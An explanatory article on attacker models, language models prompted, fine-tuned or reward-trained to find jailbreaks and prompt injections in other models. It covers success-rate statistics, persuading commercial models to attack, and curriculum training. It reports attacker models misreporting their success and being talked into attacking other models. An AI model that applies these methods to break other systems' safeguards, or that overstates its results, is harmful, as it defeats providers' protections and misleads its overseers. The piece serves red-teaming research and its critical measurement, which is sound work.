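# Attacker models: language models built to find jailbreaks in other language models

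## What an attacker model is and how it searches for jailbreaks

Companies that offer language models to the public set rules about what the models may help with. They enforce those rules through safeguards, which include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering what users send and what the model returns, watching for suspicious use and closing accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do something the safeguards should prevent. People write jailbreaks by hand, through trial and error, and some are very good at it. An attacker model is a language model that someone has prompted or trained to write inputs that make another language model, the target model, break its rules. The results depend heavily on whether the target is a bare model or a whole product with filters around it.

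An attacker model can search for prompt injections, a closely related kind of attack, in the same way it searches for jailbreaks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent the attack goes against. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, usually to obtain harmful content. In a prompt injection, an outside party works against the user by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the model reads during a task. The attacker typically wants to steal private data or make the model do something the user never asked for, such as deleting files or sending messages.

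### The loop

The attacker model receives a goal, such as a request that the target normally refuses, and writes an input meant to achieve it. A judge, which may be a third language model, a simpler classifier or a person, scores the target's answer. The attacker model receives the score, often with the text of the answer, and uses it to write the next attempt. The loop stops at the first success or when the attacker has used up its attempt budget, the number of tries it may make against one target for one goal.

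One pass through the loop has a compact form, which Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use as the basis for their statistics. Slightly simplified:

- q′ ~ A(· | q): the attacker model A draws an input q′, given the forbidden request q
- r ~ T(· | q′): the target T draws a reply r, given that input
- s = J(q, r): the judge J returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure

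The judge checks whether the target's reply serves the original request q, not the disguised input q′. A target that answers a harmless reading of q′ has not broken any rule.

Attacks differ mainly in how they use the score. In PAIR, a well-known method from 2023, one language model revises the input based on earlier results while another judges each round. No model's weights change, and the attacker model receives feedback only as text in its prompt. Nasr and colleagues describe two other attacks. Their search attack keeps a pool of candidate inputs, uses a language model to suggest mutations, and retains the better ones. Their reinforcement-learning attack uses the score to update the attacker model's weights. People can also act as attackers, as more than 500 did in a competition run by the same group.

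Much of an attacker model's success comes from the feedback it gets from the judge. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences against prompt injection, both designed to keep the model's attention on the user's real task. Attacks from a benchmark's fixed list succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while a search that could react to its own failures succeeded more than 95% of the time. The second kind is called an adaptive attack, meaning that the attacker designs or adjusts it for the particular defence it faces.

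### What an outsider sees and what a developer sees

How much a failed attempt reveals depends on the attacker's access to the target model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. With full access, the attacker has the target's parameters, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the output. With partial access, the attacker gets the probabilities the target assigns to possible outputs. With the least access, it gets only the finished text.

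An ordinary customer of a closed commercial model is usually in the last position. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so everybody has full access to it. A developer has full access to its own model and can also read things that customers may never see, such as the reasoning the model produces before its answer and the scores that the filters assign. Anthropic's system card (a developer's published document about a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes some uses of this access. Staff read the model's reasoning text and examined which internal features became active during suspicious behaviour. They also let an auditing model set the target's instructions, feed it simulated tool results and rewind a conversation to try another line. An outsider with programming access can imitate some of the auditing model's methods but can't examine the internal features.

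An outsider learns little from a refusal, because the reply is much the same whether the input nearly worked or was hopeless. Someone who can see a filter's score can tell which of two failures came closer and use that to improve the next attempt. Full access to the model also allows gradient-based attacks, but Nasr and colleagues regard these as unreliable on language models, because text comes in discrete pieces and a small change of wording can shift the model's behaviour unpredictably. They generally recommend methods that work directly on the text, as attacker models do.

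### Three degrees of customisation

The simplest way to make an attacker model is to prompt an existing language model without training it further. The prompt explains the task and may include examples of inputs that worked. Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.5 used Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, though the instructions covered many kinds of bad behaviour besides jailbreaks.

Developers can go further by fine-tuning the model on a collection of inputs that have already succeeded as jailbreaks. This makes the model more likely to write similar inputs, so the kinds of jailbreaks it learns to produce depend on what was in the collection.

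Training by reward makes the attacker model less dependent on demonstrated attacks. The model writes an input, the target replies, the judge scores the reply, and training raises the probability of inputs that scored well. The model can find attacks that nobody demonstrated this way, but it can also settle on one trick and repeat it. In practice, developers of attacker models combine the methods. Jailbreak-R1, one of the systems that Feng and colleagues tested, starts from examples of known strategies and then goes through further training, including a stage that encourages variety.

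All three methods need access to the attacker model but not to the target's weights, so an outsider who sees only a commercial product's replies can retrain an open-weight model to attack that product.

Using an attacker model differs from using an unrestricted model to commit a crime directly. Someone who strips the refusals from an open-weight model and has it write phishing emails gets what they wanted without a second model. An attacker model's output is useful only against another system that can do something the attacker's own models cannot, such as answer a harder technical question or open a particular person's mailbox. The two uses overlap because a model without refusals will also comply with requests to write jailbreaks.

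### The first attacker models

The approach dates from early 2022, when Perez, Huang and colleagues published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. (Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find and fix its weaknesses.) They wanted to find a chatbot's harmful behaviour before release without paying people to write every test question. Their target was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, which they gave a hand-written prompt to make it act as a conversational assistant. Gopher was also the attacker model, and a smaller classifier judged whether the target's replies were offensive.

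They customised the attacker in several ways, from prompting to training. With a one-line prompt, it generated half a million questions, of which 3.7%, or about 18,000, drew an offensive reply. Adding some of the successful questions to the prompt as examples raised the rate and kept the variety. Fine-tuning on the successful questions reached a similar rate with less variety. Training with rewards raised the rate to more than 40%.

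Of the questions behind that last figure, 78% contained the word "invisible". The attacker model asked little except what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, a question that tended to draw bad replies. Perez and colleagues had foreseen this narrowing and added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Weakening the penalty raised the success rate but made the questions less varied. The 3.7% method may well have been more useful for a developer who wants a list of separate faults to fix. None of these rates can be applied to present systems, since the target had hardly any safeguards beyond its prompt.

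### Attack success rate and the attempt budget

The standard measure in this field is the attack success rate. The name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, what researchers mostly report is the share of goals. Suppose a tester has 100 forbidden requests, allows 50 attempts at each, and counts a request as broken if any attempt works. If 60 requests fall, the attack success rate is 60%, even though the great majority of the 5,000 attempts may have failed. For n requests and k attempts at each:

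ASR(k) = (1/n) × (number of requests on which the judge returns 1 at least once in k attempts)

So the attempt budget is part of the number. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a probability p = 1% of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten, 50% for 69 and 63% for 100. So a developer who tries each request once will measure a much lower success rate than an attacker who tries each one 100 times, even though the model is the same. When p is small, the chance of success depends almost entirely on p multiplied by the number of attempts, k. If a safeguard cuts p from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker can therefore offset it almost completely by making ten times as many attempts.

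The formula assumes a single fixed p and independent attempts, and real attacks often violate both assumptions.

To begin with, requests differ in difficulty. Take the 100 requests again. If each has a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts apiece will break about 63 of them. If one request succeeds every time and the other 99 never do, the single-attempt rate is also 1%, but after 100 attempts it is still 1%. Real test sets lie somewhere between. Feng and colleagues model the spread of success probabilities across requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. For large k they obtain

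ASR(k) ≈ 1 − C · k^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

and Γ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial. The share of requests that still hold out now falls as a power of k, much more slowly than the exponential fall in the simple formula. With α at 0.4, for example, ten times the attempts reduce that share to 40% of what it was. If 30 requests in 100 survive 100 attempts, about 12 survive 1,000.

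Feng and colleagues checked this on 159 requests with three automated attacks, two targets and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Measuring p separately for each request and applying the simple formula was off by 12.04 points and mostly gave predictions that were too low. This is because a request with no success in 100 attempts enters the formula as p = 0, so its predicted success rate stays at zero for any number of attempts, even though its true chance per attempt might be one in 500.

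The same experiment showed that single-attempt figures can mislead. With one attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, a trained attacker model called ADV-LLM did better than a crude method that changes letters and capitals at random. By 15 attempts the crude method had overtaken it. After 1,000 attempts, the crude method had broken 93% of the requests and ADV-LLM 75%, as scored by one of the two judges. Training had improved ADV-LLM's first attempt, but ADV-LLM still broke fewer of the hard requests than the crude method did. Jailbreak-R1, also a trained attacker model, broke practically all of them, though, so training doesn't always have this limitation.

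Attempts may also be near copies of each other. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a best-of-N figure means something only if the attempts really differ, and that the difference has to come from randomness in how the attack writes its inputs or in the target or its defences. If an attacker sends one fixed input 100 times to a target that always answers it the same way, the effective budget is one attempt. The paper recommends counting how many distinct replies the N attempts produced. The "invisible" questions of 2022 would be a milder case, since their wording varied but they were so alike in substance that one repair might have stopped most of them.

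Feedback can break independence in the opposite direction. The loop is meant to give later attempts a better chance than earlier ones, and when it does, the simple formula understates the risk.

Recent prompt-injection results show the combined effect of these factors. The table compares published rates with those calculated from the single-attempt rate using the simple formula. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

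| Target | One attempt | Larger budget | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

Every measured rate is lower than the formula predicts, and rounding of the small single-attempt rates does not fully explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that some test cases are easier to break than others, so early attempts break the easier ones and later attempts face the harder ones. Near-duplicate attempts would also produce lower rates, though, and the totals alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the formula is a poor predictor here. The single-attempt rate is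 a worse one, since the rate for Opus 4.5 rises from under 5% with one attempt to 63% with repeated attempts.

### Why published rates do not form a ranking

Comparing success rates from different publications mostly does not show which model is safest or which attack is strongest. The first reason is that budgets differ. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a 2023 comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. For the 89% figure, a request counted as broken if the best of 392 replies succeeded, while the 31% figure was based on a single reply per request.

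A fair test would also measure how often repeating a plain request succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues sent requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from 2023, sampling 50 responses to each with high randomness. The judge counted at least one success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier evaluation with a similar budget, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model. The two evaluations used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the jailbreak's design added little beyond what repeated attempts achieve.

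Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many replies each was allowed. On Vicuna, another small open-weight model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat a fixed science-fiction template by 64% to 32% when the rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 replies and the template one. When both were allowed five, the template won by 66% to 16%. The cut to five also left the rewriting attack with fewer starting points, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the number of replies alone.

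Judges differ even more. In the same study, attacks that translate the request into a rarely used language scored 96.0% with a judge that only looks for the absence of refusal phrases, and 2.7% with a language model that checks whether the reply is specific and convincing. Many of the replies that the first judge counted as successes only translated the request back into English. The study covers three small models and 50 requests, and nobody has independently validated its stricter judge in this setting, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but a gap that wide is hard to dismiss. Using the same judge throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between models, because a judge may err more on one model's style of answer than on another's. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true success rate is 50% on both targets and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the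 measured rates average 60% and 46%.

Test sets vary in what they count as forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one collection with ten requests labeled as political activities, all of which supposedly broke OpenAI's usage policy. They found that one clearly broke it, seven were borderline and two were plainly fine, so a model that properly answers those two gets a worse score.

The success rate against a model also depends on its environment, its safeguards and the benchmark. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, while the 17.8% in the table above is for the same model operating a graphical interface. Safeguards around the model lowered the attack success rate over 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1% in the graphical interface. For Opus 4.8 as a coding agent, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attack tool from the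 security firm Gray Swan succeeded in 7.03% of attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. Schneier on Security quotes 0.5% for Opus 4.8 from a different benchmark, and any of these three numbers could appear in a headline as the model's rate.

Comparisons within one test are more reliable. On a single benchmark, with a budget of 15 attempts for each model, Schneier on Security reports 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures support a claim about those models on that benchmark, but they are much weaker evidence about a product with other filters or an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence largely by the procedure of the paper that had proposed it, and they warn that the resulting figures are not necessarily comparable across defences.

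## Making a language model willing and able to attack

Commercial language models are usually trained to refuse requests for help with jailbreaking another model, and a model that refuses is useless as an attacker. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, note that earlier researchers mostly avoided this problem by choosing attackers with very little safety training, such as the open-weight Vicuna 13B. That choice excluded more capable models that might have written better attacks.

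An attacker model needs to be both willing and skilled, and a model doesn't always have both qualities. Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) tried several commercial models as attackers in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*. GPT-4o readily took part but wrote poor attacks. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept going back to refusing, even when it had just agreed to help. The October version was both willing and skilled.

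### A written instruction

The simplest approach is to tell a capable model to attack and hope that it complies. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) did this in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* with four models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. All four are reasoning models, which work through a problem in private text before they answer. Each attacker received standing instructions that contained one of 70 forbidden requests. It then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models, with no human involved. The targets saw the whole conversation but not the attacker's private planning.

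Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5, with the top score reserved for guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. Hagendorff and colleagues also scored 100 of the replies by hand, and the human and machine averages were close. Neither the people nor the models could check whether all of the harmful answers were correct.

The paper's headline success rate is 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests drew a top-scoring reply at least once across all pairings of attacker and target. With four attackers, nine targets and ten turns, each request drew 360 replies. That gave it very many chances to succeed, so the rate is almost useless for estimating how likely a given attacker is to break a given target.

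The results for individual targets are more informative than the headline figure, which makes all nine look nearly defenceless, though each result still pools four attackers. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61%, OpenAI's o4-mini to 34%, Llama 3.1 70B to 33% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86%, or two requests out of 70.

The attackers differed almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring reply from at least one target on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 often explained its strategy in its messages, which revealed its plan to the target. It also confused the two roles and began trying to prevent a jailbreak instead of performing one. Targets refused about a third of its messages. After obtaining a harmful answer, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised what had happened, cited ethical concerns and withdrew.

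Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning models make jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts. I think that conclusion should be qualified to account for who supplied the skill.

Simply telling the attacker model to jailbreak the target did not appear to work. The instructions that worked explained how to build up a conversation, what to do after a refusal and which persuasive tactics to try. Hagendorff and colleagues had refined them through extensive pretesting. The attackers mostly stuck to the suggested tactics. Once someone has written such instructions, a non-expert who gets hold of them can reuse them on any request. The researchers kept theirs private.

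The paper also concludes that reasoning ability is essential. As a control, the team gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, a model without a private reasoning stage, for ten of the requests. Only four of 900 replies reached the top score. One control model is weak evidence, though, and DeepSeek-V3's conversations had a higher average harm score (0.885) than those of Qwen3 235B, which does reason (0.55 over the full set of requests). Reasoning is evidently not sufficient. It may not be necessary either, since none of the attackers that Kritz and colleagues used was a reasoning model.

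### Persuading a commercial model to attack others

Kritz and colleagues had an experienced red-teamer talk to Claude 3.5 Sonnet until it knowingly agreed to help with jailbreaking, then add some general advice on technique. The team saved this exchange and placed it at the start of every later session, so that the model always started from a point where it had already agreed. The same text, unedited, also turned models from Google and OpenAI into attackers.

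After that, the process ran automatically. The attacker model planned an attack around one of nine human-written strategies, held a conversation with the target, and reviewed the transcript together with a judge's verdict. If the attack failed, it tried again with its earlier failures still in its context. The team used an outside judge because the attackers too often claimed success for replies that looked alarming but contained nothing harmful. The attackers also sometimes refused after having agreed to take part, usually while planning the first attempt. A stock message reminding them of their agreement got most of them to continue.

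The team tested the two best attackers on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of forbidden requests. Against GPT-4o, the results table gives 93.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 91.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the abstract swaps the two figures. Human red-teamers reached 98.0%. Each figure is again the share of requests on which an attack succeeded, and each attacker could hold as many as 90 conversations per request, ten for each of the nine strategies.

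GPT-4o dates from 2024 and OpenAI has since replaced it, so the figures are a poor guide to how today's models would do. Results differed even among models of the time, and the same two attackers scored only 24.0% and 14.5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model was not especially secure in general, since three other attacks in the same comparison scored between 66.5% and 91.2% on it, although two of those figures come from the attacks' own developers and a slightly smaller set of requests.

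The method exploits a provider's safeguards against its model helping someone attack a model, which are separate from its safeguards against harmful answers. Kritz and colleagues argue that if the safeguards against helping with attacks are weaker, an adversary can concentrate on breaking them once and leave the individual harmful requests to the resulting attacker. The attacker and target may even be the same model. Once persuaded to help, Gemini 1.5 Pro jailbroke Gemini 1.5 Pro on 91.0% of the requests.

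Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed to attack, but when the team had it attack another copy of itself, the copy complied with only 14.5% of the requests. At least by this method, it was easier to get the model to attack than to get most harmful answers from it. An adversary would mainly use such an attacker against other companies' models.

Providers might be less strict about a model's willingness to attack because red-teaming is legitimate work, and a model that refused all of it would be no help to the people who do it. In this experiment the persuaded models justified their help as safety research, which it was. Kritz and colleagues call it arguable whether the behaviour counts as misalignment at all. A model usually can't tell from a conversation whether the target's owner has consented.

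It remains unknown how much weaker the safeguards against agreeing to attack generally are. The experiment relied on one skilled person and did not measure how much effort that person needed, and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly resisted. Scale AI, which did the work, still considered it easy enough to turn models into attackers that it withheld the conversation used to persuade them.

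### Fine-tuning on past attacks

Anyone who has a model's weights can make it willing to attack by fine-tuning it, without having to persuade it. Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned 22 open-weight models on examples of compliance to remove their refusals while trying to preserve their general abilities. Fine-tuning on attacks that have worked before can also teach a model some of the skill it needs.

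In *MasterKey*, an early example, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected jailbreaks that people had written, expanded the collection and fine-tuned a language model on it. On the chatbots of the day, an average of 21.58% of the resulting queries succeeded, against 7.33% for existing jailbreaks. The existing ones had worked only on OpenAI's chatbots, while the new ones also succeeded on Google's Bard (14.51%) and Microsoft's Bing Chat (13.63%). These percentages count single queries, so they aren't directly comparable with the higher ones above, which count requests broken within many attempts. A query counted as successful if the chatbot tried to answer, whether or not the answer was correct. All of these products have since changed so much that the result is now of historical interest.

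The more recent *Jailbreak Mimicry* (Ntais, 2025) used the base version of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, as the attacker. The base version had been trained to continue text, but not to follow or refuse instructions. Ntais fine-tuned it on several hundred pairs, each a forbidden request and the same request disguised as part of a story, a game design or a professional task. He then gave it 200 further requests and allowed one attempt at each.

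| Target | Requests broken in one attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81.0% |
| Llama 3 | 79.5% |
| GPT-4 | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0% |

Only 1.5% of the requests succeeded when sent to GPT-OSS-20B without a disguise. The success rate was 12.0% when Ntais simply asked an untrained model to disguise them, and 45.2% for jailbreaks written by people. Training made a large difference on this target.

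However, several features of the test favor the attacker. Ntais had checked the training examples against GPT-OSS-20B and kept those that worked, so the 81.0% was scored against the same model used to select the training data. With Llama 3, a filter sometimes deleted the harmful reply after the model had written it, but Ntais still counted a success, reasoning that an attacker could read the text as it appeared. A product that checks the reply before showing it would have blocked those attacks. The test requests also came from the same public collection as most of the training requests. Hagendorff and colleagues had rejected that collection for their own study partly because many of its entries repeat each other, so some of the test requests may have been nearly identical to requests in the training set.

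Ntais also tried to fine-tune Llama 3 8B, which had gone through safety training, and reports that it failed completely to learn the task. The paper gives no data on the failure. Panfilov and colleagues turned Llama 3 8B into a working attacker by first removing its refusals, so safety training probably adds a step to building an attacker rather than preventing it.

What fine-tuning on examples cannot supply follows from its objective. In the notation used earlier, q is a forbidden request, q′ an input that disguises it, and A the attacker model, here with adjustable weights θ. For a collection of N successful pairs, training chooses θ to minimise

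L(θ) = −Σ log A_θ(q′ᵢ | qᵢ), summed over i = 1 to N

Training makes the model as likely as possible to produce the collected attacks. The target T and the judge J do not appear in the formula and matter only beforehand, when someone decides which examples to keep.

The collection contains no failures, so the model never learns which attempts a target refuses or why. If the provider repairs the weakness that the examples exploited, the attacker keeps writing the same kind of input until someone collects new examples. Ntais reports that his attacker applied a familiar disguise to an unfamiliar request, but that is easier than finding a new disguise. He names learning from reward as the way to discover attacks outside the examples, and MasterKey already included a final training step that favoured inputs that had worked.

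### How capable the attacker has to be

In all of these experiments, people supplied part of the attacker's skill through instructions, strategies or examples. Panfilov and colleagues asked how much an attack's success depends on the attacker model's general ability, particularly compared with the target's.

They set their 22 attackers against 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and tested more than 600 pairings. The attackers used four published methods, including PAIR, on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. A judge not used in the attacks scored the replies afterwards, and for each pairing the team kept the result of the most successful method. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

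Averaged over the targets, an attacker's success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. For a single target, success depended on the gap between the two scores. Panfilov and colleagues express scores and success rates as log-odds, which stretch the ends of the scale so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%:

- logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))
- δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)
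- logit(ASR) = k·δ + b

They fitted k and b separately for each target. The median values, leaving out targets that the model fitted badly, were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. Solving for the success rate gives an S-shaped curve:

ASR = 1 / (1 + e^(0.79 − 1.73δ))

The best attacker in the study scored about 62% on the exam. For an attacker at that level, the formula gives these predictions:

| Target's exam score | Gap δ | Predicted success rate |
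|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.90 | 68% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | −0.90 | 9% |

An attacker that scores the same as its target breaks about a third of the requests in 25 attempts. It would need to score about 86% to break half of them on the target that scores 80%. The relation also implies that a deployed model becomes easier to attack over time, even if it does not change, because attackers can switch to stronger open-weight models as they are released.

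The curve has passed one reasonable test. Panfilov and colleagues fitted it to targets from the Qwen2.5 family and found that it matched success rates on closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI fairly well. But all of those closed models outscored every attacker, so the test covers only the lower end of the curve.

For some models, general capability is a poor predictor of how well they attack or resist attacks. Llama 2, in all three sizes, and Llama 3 8B resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect this was due to safety training, since Llama 2 was known for refusing even harmless requests and Llama 3 8B had apparently trained on attacks. Hagendorff and colleagues found a similar pattern. Llama 3.1 70B is older and generally weaker than DeepSeek-V3, yet it gave top-scoring answers to only 33% of the requests, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-V3.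 Some models, such as GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B, were also far worse at attacking than their general ability would suggest.

An exam score is only a proxy for the abilities that make a model a good attacker. Attack success correlated most strongly with scores on the social-science parts of the exam and less with scores on the technical parts, and Panfilov and colleagues speculate that the abilities that matter are persuasion and psychological insight. This is weak evidence at most, because capable models do better at every subject, which makes all the correlations high.

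By contrast, giving two small attackers a series of stronger judges hardly changed the share of requests on which they succeeded within 25 attempts, even though the stronger judges were better at picking out the most promising attempt. The experiment used only PAIR. It doesn't contradict the large gains from feedback that Nasr and colleagues found, because it varied the quality of the judge but never removed the feedback.

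Panfilov and colleagues also use the curve to forecast that human red-teamers will lose effectiveness as models improve. They represent a person by a fixed exam score of 89.8%. This seems to be the weakest part of the paper. People learn from each success and reuse tricks across requests, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody has shown that a person's exam scores predict how well they can jailbreak models.

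The relation may also fail for attackers trained specifically for the task, because training can improve a model's attacks without improving its exam score. Later versions of the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describe reward-trained attackers with only one billion parameters that jailbroke much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework might miss such an improvement, but add that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones.

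## Training an attacker model by reward

Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, lets an attacker model learn from the target's replies to prompts it writes itself, which fine-tuning on past attacks does not. This works only if some of the attacker's early attempts succeed. Often none do when the target has good safety training, and much of the recent research is about solving that problem.

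### The objective

As before, q is a forbidden request, A_θ the attacker model with adjustable weights θ, T the target and J the judge. Training looks for the weights that maximise

R(θ) = E[ J(q, r) ], where q′ ~ A_θ(· | q) and r ~ T(· | q′)

E is the average over the requests in the training set, the inputs the attacker might write, and the replies the target might give. If the judge returns only 0 or 1, R(θ) is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the requests. If the judge gives scores on a scale, R(θ) is the average score.

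Training updates only the attacker's weights, θ, while the target stays fixed, unlike in self-play, where the defender trains too. The formula depends on the target only through its replies, so the basic method doesn't need the target's weights. Training usually ends before the real attack begins, although some attackers keep updating their weights during the attack.

R(θ) measures success on one attempt, so it can rank attackers differently than the share of requests they break over many attempts would. An attacker that always succeeds on half of the requests and never on the rest scores 0.5, while one with a 20% chance of success on each attempt at any request scores 0.2, so training favors the first. With 20 independent attempts per request, however, the first still breaks half of the requests, while the second breaks almost 99%.

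### From scores to new weights

A mark of 40 out of 100 is a good result on a request where most attempts get 10, and a poor one where most get 80. A common training method therefore compares attempts at the same request with each other. The attacker writes a group of inputs for one request, the judge scores the reply to each, and each input gets a number called its advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

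Training makes inputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Slightly simplified, each step reduces

L(θ) = −Σ advantageᵢ · log A_θ(q′ᵢ | q), summed over the inputs in the group

This is the formula for fine-tuning on past attacks with two changes. The attacker writes the examples itself, and each example has a weight. The weight is negative if the attempt did worse than the group's average, so the attacker also learns from failures.

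Suppose a group has 64 attempts and the judge returns 0 or 1. If half of them succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only one succeeds, it gets about +7.9 and each failure gets −0.13, so a rare success has a large effect. If none succeeds, every score equals the mean. The formula then divides zero by zero, which in practice counts as an advantage of zero, and the attacker learns nothing from the group. It also learns nothing when all 64 succeed, but by then it has little left to learn.

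### When almost every attempt fails

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all 64 fail with probability (1 − p)^64.

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups of 64 without a success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 53% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.4% |

In the last row, about one group in 157 contains a success, and the attacker writes about 10,000 inputs for each success. Larger groups don't help much, because a group would need about 6,900 attempts for a 50% chance of containing one. Researchers call this the sparse-reward problem.

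If an attacker learns nothing from a group of attempts, its chance of success is just as small in the next group. Once that chance reaches one in 100, nearly half of the groups contain a success and the attacker improves much faster. A few lucky attempts early on can therefore decide how a whole training run turns out, which probably explains some of the large differences between otherwise identical runs.

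Rewards can also be sparse because the attacker refuses to write attacks, and training can't reinforce attacks that the model never writes. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, used the small open-weight model Qwen3.5 9B as their attacker. When they trained it directly against a target on a single goal, it often refused and learned nothing. They had to fine-tune it to weaken its refusals before direct training could start.

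There are three main remedies:

- Graded scores give partial credit, so that the attacker can learn which of its failures came closer.
- Easier versions of the target refuse less often, so the attacker gets some successes to learn from before, or alongside, its attempts on the harder version.
- Training on many goals at once lets the attacker learn from the easy ones and use what it has learned on the hard ones.

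Training an attacker with graded scores or on many goals requires only the target's replies. Training it against an easier version of the target usually requires the target's weights, because the most direct way to make one is to fine-tune a copy to stop refusing. A weaker form of this method requires only control over the target's standing instructions. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained against two versions of one target that differed only in these instructions, with the harder version told to be vigilant about security. A developer or customer who writes the instructions can do the same, but an ordinary user of a finished product can't.

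Partial credit helps only if some failed attempts score higher than others. The judge that Burzyński and colleagues used could give any mark from 0 to 100, but it gave 0 to a reply that merely avoided refusing or stayed general. If a target refuses every attempt, every attempt scores 0, just as it would with a yes-or-no judge. A more generous judge would give the attacker more to learn from, but it would also reward the attacker for getting useless replies.

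### One hard goal or many goals

Burzyński and colleagues compared direct training with two methods that use a modified target. In their own method, the curriculum of models, the attacker starts with a version of the target that rarely refuses and gradually works up to the original. The other method uses a reward devised by Transluce, an AI research organisation. This reward scores replies from a modified target that complies more readily, then corrects each score for how likely the original target would be to give that reply. Both methods, as the team applied them, need the target's weights.

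The targets were two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Every goal was to get instructions for making a dangerous or illegal substance, and the judge counted a reply as a success only if it met every item on a strict checklist.

In the first experiment, the team trained a separate attacker for each goal. It tested four goals on Gemma with private reasoning on, the same four with reasoning off, and four different goals on GPT-OSS, for a total of 12 combinations of goal and target setup. It ran the training three times for each combination, using different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run.

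Direct training succeeded in only one of the 12 combinations, where an average of 16% of single attempts worked. Transluce's reward also had a notable success rate, 10%, in only one. The curriculum had the highest average in all 12, but its averages ranged from under 1% to 61%, and results often varied between repeat runs. In one combination, the three runs ended with success rates between 0% and 26%. Every curriculum run found some jailbreaks on GPT-OSS, but several found none on Gemma.

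These goals favoured the curriculum. Burzyński and colleagues had deliberately picked requests that the original target refused in thousands of attempts made before training, but that a version with weakened refusals readily answered. Training directly against the original target therefore gave the attacker almost no successes to learn from, while an easier target was bound to provide them. The experiment shows that a curriculum can solve the sparse-reward problem where it is severe, but not how often it is that severe.

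The second experiment is more informative about that. The team trained each attacker on eight goals together, without choosing them for difficulty, and tested it on 39 others held out of training. The table gives the average share of single attempts that succeeded on the held-out goals.

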